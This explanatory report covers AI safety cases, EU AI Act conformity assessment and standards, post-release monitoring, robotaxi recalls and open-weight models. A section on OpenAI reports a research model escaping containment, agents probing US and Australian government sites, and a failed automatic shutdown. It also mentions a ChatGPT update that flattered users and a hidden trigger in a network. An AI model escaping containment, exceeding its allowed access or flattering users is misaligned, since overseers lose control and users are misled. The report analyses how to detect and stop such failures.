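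A well-known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. Even a long safety case full of evidence can have gaps. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

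One remedy is to write the objections into the case, as *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) recommends for language models. This makes the case more honest, but it works only if somebody keeps looking for new attacks.

### Who checks the evidence

The AI Act calls the check before sale a *conformity assessment*. For most uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU law. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards or official EU specifications in full. A notified body will also normally examine the X-ray tool under device law.

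Self-assessment costs little, and the provider knows its system best. But the provider profits from a favourable answer, and it can choose the test, the limit and the images. The main deterrent to a lenient assessment is that an authority may later ask for the documents and find them inadequate.

A notified body is more independent, although the manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees. It also relies heavily on documents. In a 2017 case about a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the device law of the time to inspect devices or make unannounced visits. The current Medical Devices Regulation requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

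Regulators can demand more evidence than a notified body can, but in Europe they usually get involved after release. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documents and data, and in some circumstances its source code. In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical devices before sale.

For the most capable models, outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute do much of the checking. They often have more relevant expertise than traditional inspectors, but they mostly depend on developers for access and generally have no power to stop a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

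Whoever checks the X-ray tool should ask how many collapsed lungs the test included, who chose them, how many versions the maker tried, and what evidence links a missed case to harm. An assessor who sees only "95% accurate" in a report cannot answer any of these questions.

### The presumption of compliance

Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. Public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply, as the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains. Voluntary codes of practice do not have this effect.

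The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The work fell far behind schedule, and in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced exceptional measures to speed it up.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft included requirements for testing, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents. The Commission had considered an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but decided that its concept of risk differed too much from the AI Act's.

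CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration. It supports Article 17, on how a provider organises its work. A company could have excellent procedures for testing its X-ray tool and still sell one that misses too many collapsed lungs. For that, the relevant requirements are in Articles 9 and 15, and their standards are not ready:

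| Standard | Subject | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; publication forecast for March 2027 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | In preparation |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In preparation |

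Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, counted 35 AI standards in development at the European committee in July. The one on robustness is among the least advanced. The committee first planned a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, and DIN, the German standards body, listed it in its *AI trustworthiness framework* with a start date of May 2025. The committee later made robustness a separate part, for which DIN gives a start date of 4 August 2026.

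EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft on robustness would have to appear by the end of 2026 to be ready when the first high-risk requirements apply in December 2027. Providers can comply without a standard, but they would have to justify their own methods.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC write these standards. It argued that a few large technology companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. The standards have legal effects and concern fundamental rights, so the group wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes published.

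The European Commission defended the process in its reply to the Ombudsman. It pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also argued that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

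But the Commission also confirmed some of the criticism. It has no official figures on how many experts represent industry, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations without consent. The Commission said it could check that a standard matches the law, but could not interfere with the standard's technical content. A count of experts would also be a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and a small charity often cannot.

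According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The critics are therefore only partly right that private standards bodies are settling questions of value. The draft leaves the most important one, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider, which is even further from democratic control.

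A general standard could hardly set one number for every product. But one of the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards is that they should leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, the X-ray tool's maker could set a limit of ten serious harms a year, document its reasons and follow every step. It could then claim the presumption of compliance, and an authority that thought the limit was too high would have to prove it.

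Germany's public consultation on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the text may still change. The committee could keep the general method and add limits for particular fields, or require providers to publish the limits they choose. Publishing them would at least let patients and competitors see which makers had accepted more risk.

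## Monitoring, overriding and recalling a released system

A safety case describes a system at release. After that, the hospital may buy a new scanner, doctors may start to trust the X-ray tool too much, the maker may update the model, and attackers may find new methods. This is why Principle 1.4 covers a system's entire lifecycle. The OECD adds that the decision to retire a system can come at any point during its operation.

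The EU AI Act also has duties that continue after release, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable in use. That assumption is reasonable for an X-ray classifier but poor for AI agents, whose behaviour depends on the tools and websites they encounter. Regulators who make only occasional checks on these agents have few ways to intervene.

### What the AI Act requires after release

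Monitoring starts with event logs, which high-risk systems must record automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log for the X-ray tool would include each image's score, the scanner, the software version, and when a doctor opened the image. Without a record of the scanner, nobody could trace a rise in misses to one machine. Six months is short, because an injured patient may not sue for years.

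Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The guidance replaces a binding template that the European Union had planned.

The monitoring plan should compare results with the original risk limit, not with the previous month's results. If a tool's detection rate falls by half a percentage point every month, each month's result looks close to the last, but after a year the rate has fallen by six points.

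A hospital that has reason to think the tool is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must then investigate the cause. After a serious incident, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A provider that retrains its models often should therefore keep a copy of every version it releases.

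A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to it. The table gives the reporting deadlines, counted from when the company learns of the incident, and the equivalent deadlines under two other sets of EU rules.

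| Event | AI Act, high-risk systems | Medical device law | Code of practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious threat to public health | No separate deadline | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
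| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days | 15 days, or 10 if unanticipated | 15 days |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | May 2021 | August 2025, for companies that signed |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's chapter on high-risk requirements but not its chapter on monitoring and incident reporting, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the monitoring and reporting duties cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until the later dates, so a provider could hardly breach the reporting duty before then. Older models that are exempt from the high-risk requirements are also exempt from the monitoring duty, although they are more likely to have drifted.

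Most reports will go to national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises must report to that office instead, and it passes the information on.

The X-ray tool's maker will still report injuries under medical device law after 2028, because the AI Act limits its own reporting duty for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. If the tool misses a collapsed lung but a doctor spots it in time, nobody is hurt, so there is no serious incident. But device law also requires the maker to report a statistically significant increase in such cases if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and to decide in advance how it will detect one.

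If a high-risk system does not comply with the AI Act, its provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Withdrawal* stops further supply, while a *recall* also covers systems that customers already have, which are returned, taken out of service or disabled. An authority that receives a report of a serious incident must take appropriate measures within seven days.

All the reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never looks for missed cases can go a long time with nothing to report.

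### How soon monitoring would catch the new scanner

In the earlier example, the maker tested the tool on the new scanners before using it to sort their images. Suppose instead that the hospital changed scanners without telling the maker. The hospital has about 83 patients with a collapsed lung each month. The tool missed about 4 of them with the old scanners and misses about 10 with the new ones.

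The number of misses in a month varies by chance, so the maker has to choose an alarm level in advance. The chance of nine or more misses is 2.3% if the tool still misses 5% of cases, and 68% if it misses 12%, the new rate.

| Alarm level | False alarms with the old scanners | Problem caught in the first month | Caught within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 misses | One every 18 months | 79% | 96% |
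| 9 misses | One every 3.6 years | 68% | 90% |
| 10 misses | One every 10 years | 54% | 79% |

Each month of delay leads to about six extra misses, or 0.23 serious harms at the usual rate, while a false alarm takes a few days of staff time. The maker should therefore probably choose eight.

Counting serious harms directly would be much slower. Even with the new scanners, there is a 45% chance of seeing none in the first two months.

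A monthly alarm is also slow to catch a small decline. If detection slipped from 95% to the specification's limit of 93%, an alarm set at nine misses would go off in only 13% of months, so the average wait would be about eight months. A running total of misses above the expected number works better because small excesses add up.

These figures assume that the hospital knows about every miss by the end of the month. In practice, it discovers a miss only when a doctor reads the image or the patient gets worse. If it has discovered half of the month's misses by then, it would see about 5 instead of 10, which looks like an ordinary month, and the chance of reaching 9 would fall from 68% to 6%.

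The maker can partly correct for this by comparing the incomplete count with the usual count at the same stage. With the old scanners, the hospital would have known of only about two misses by then, so the maker could set the alarm at six. That raises the chance of catching the problem in the first month to 38%. It doesn't correct for misses that nobody ever discovers, such as those in cases doctors only glance at.

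Some signals, such as the number of images the tool flags, do not depend on a diagnosis. The tool normally flags about 96 images a week. If the new scanners' images get lower scores and the number falls to 77, the hospital would see about 154 flags in two weeks instead of 192. A count that low would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of normal two-week periods. Such a drop is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the tool is missing more collapsed lungs, since there may just be fewer false alarms.

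A doctor who rechecked a random sample of 1,000 unflagged images would expect to find 0.5 missed cases with the old scanners and about 1.3 with the new ones, a difference too small to notice. The doctor would find more missed cases by rechecking images that scored just below the threshold.

Combining results from several hospitals brings the fastest improvement. Ten hospitals with the new scanner would together have about 23 misses a week instead of 10. But the maker must group the results by scanner, because the increase would nearly disappear if it averaged those ten hospitals with 190 others that still had the old scanner.

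The maker should keep counting misses after it corrects the tool. With the lower threshold from the earlier example, it would expect about five a month. If the correction had failed, the chance of five or fewer misses in the next month would be only 6%.

### Recalls of automated cars

American vehicle recalls are the most developed example of correcting automated systems after release. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and fix the defect for free. Fixing the defect with an update sent over the internet still counts as a recall.

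The law defines a safety defect as one that poses an unreasonable risk, but companies usually decide on recalls themselves, often under pressure from NHTSA, without a court finding that such a defect exists.

| Recall | Behaviour treated as a safety defect | Vehicles | Remedy | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | Pulling over after a crash instead of staying still | 950 | Software that keeps the car still | Unknown |
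| Tesla, December 2023 | Autopilot controls that may not prevent misuse by drivers | About 2 million | More alerts and checks | Doubtful |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update | Apparently |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update | Not fully |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | Almost 4,000 | Changes to freeway driving | Probably not fully |
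| Waymo, November 2026 (two recalls) | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | For closed lanes, no freeway driving until a final fix | Too early to tell |

The Cruise recall followed the October 2023 crash in San Francisco that Koopman and Widen discuss. A car driven by a human had first thrown a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision that followed as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

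Cruise estimated that, without the new software, a similar event with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Serious crashes in Waymo's human benchmark are more frequent, at about one every 5 million miles. Cruise recalled the cars anyway, which fits Koopman's argument that a good average is not enough.

Nobody learned whether the update worked on public roads, because Cruise had already stopped its driverless service and never restarted it. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. A regulator that relies on a company's reports can misjudge a defect if they omit the most important fact.

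Tesla's recall concerned drivers who stopped paying attention, as in the *Benavides* case. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out an update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched the system on, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

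In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot update was enough. Tesla had reported at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Two million cars will have some crashes whatever the software does, so the 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed. NHTSA would need to compare the number of crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, since inattentive drivers are probably the least likely to choose stricter supervision.

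Waymo's recalls had mixed results. It had already installed the fix for gates and chains when it announced that recall in May 2025, and NHTSA closed its investigation two months later. Waymo finished installing the school bus update on 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the school bus recall had worked, though Waymo had reported no collisions.

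The larger number of incidents after the update shows that the problem persisted, but not that the cars got worse, because the fleet drove for nearly a year after the update. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need about 15,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars now pass fewer than 1 in 5,000 stopped school buses. A company can need months to find out whether an update works, even if it can install the update in days.

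In June 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Waymo continued its normal service on surface streets (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

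Five months later, Waymo issued another recall for a very similar problem, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final fix and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. This recall suggests that the earlier changes did not cover every kind of closure. On the same day, Waymo also recalled the cars for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Both of that day's recalls covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

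A recall can cover a whole fleet because the cars share the same software. Unlike a worn brake, which affects one car, a software fault that causes a car to misread a road sign can affect all of them. A company that runs its own fleet can update or restrict every car at once, whereas General Motors had to write to its truck owners and rely on them to read the letter.

### OpenAI's training pause and halt system

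Principle 1.4 also covers systems in development. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped an internal research model that had gained limited internet access from an environment meant to be closed. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

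OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after agents probed US government sites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. KSL dates the incident to 2 September, while TechSpot gives 20 September. OpenAI planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved, which amounts to decommissioning that model.

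In this incident, detection worked but the override failed. A company therefore has to test its off switch separately from its detection, preferably by stopping real jobs without warning the people who run them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards the company now uses from training to release, including a central system that can stop any model running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system itself breaks down, the models' output also stops, whereas a fault in many off switches would leave the machine running.

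The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, software had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff had to pause the run unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A model could therefore run for an hour after the software detected a problem before the 35 seconds began, so faster detection and decisions would save more time than shortening the 35 seconds.

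OpenAI also published guidelines in September that address some of these delays. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that training must pause automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. Staff must store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause, publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. This would be an improvement on what happened after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026. The authorities there did not hear about it until September, TechSpot reported.

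These are OpenAI's own rules, and it can change them. Outside checks have already been useful. KSL reports that in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

### When stopping is dangerous

OpenAI could halt its research models quickly, in part because no customers depended on them. When a system is in use, people also need an alternative if it is stopped. The AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state.

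For the X-ray tool, a doctor can override one output by moving a patient up the queue. Switching off the whole tool is harder. If nobody sorted the images, all 83 patients with a collapsed lung each month would wait in the ordinary queue. If waiting there were as dangerous as it is for missed patients now, about 3.3 patients a month would be seriously harmed, compared with 0.4 with the defective tool and about 0.16 if staff sorted the images by eye. The hospital should therefore switch off the tool only once staff are ready to take over. It should also practise the handover, because staff who have not sorted images for two years may have become slower and less accurate.

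During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out and blocked other vehicles. The cars had sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and too many requests arrived at once. Stopping is sensible when one car cannot determine what to do, but hundreds of cars stopping together can obstruct ambulances.

Thousands of companies may build products on one general-purpose model. If the developer hosts the model, it can repair the model for everyone by restoring an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, a few days after an update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. But even a repair can cause problems for a company that tested its product with the replaced version. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, then quickly restored one of them, GPT-4o, for paying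 users after complaints.

Developers can reduce these problems by letting customers stay on a fixed version for a stated period and by announcing retirement dates well in advance. But a developer may have to withdraw a dangerously flawed model without notice, so any company whose product affects safety needs a second model or a manual procedure that it has already tested.

### Models that nobody can recall

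A developer cannot practically recall an open-weight model. It can delete its own copy, publish a corrected version and warn users, but it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the main website for sharing such models, but other users still had the files and put them back online.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop the provider from distributing more copies and put pressure on websites that host them. It would not remove copies already on private computers, and someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install a safer version.

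Companies further along the supply chain still have some control. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open-weight model has to monitor the product and correct it if the model turns out to be defective. If the X-ray tool's maker had started from a free pre-trained network and later learned that the network contained a hidden trigger, the maker could replace it at every hospital it supplied, but not in anyone else's software.

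A developer that plans to release a model's weights should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before release than one that hosts the model. A developer hosting a model can start with a few users, watch for problems and withdraw the model if its risk limit turns out to be wrong. Because a developer cannot correct copies of weights it has released, it needs a larger safety margin and has to allow in advance for users who will remove the safeguards and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.
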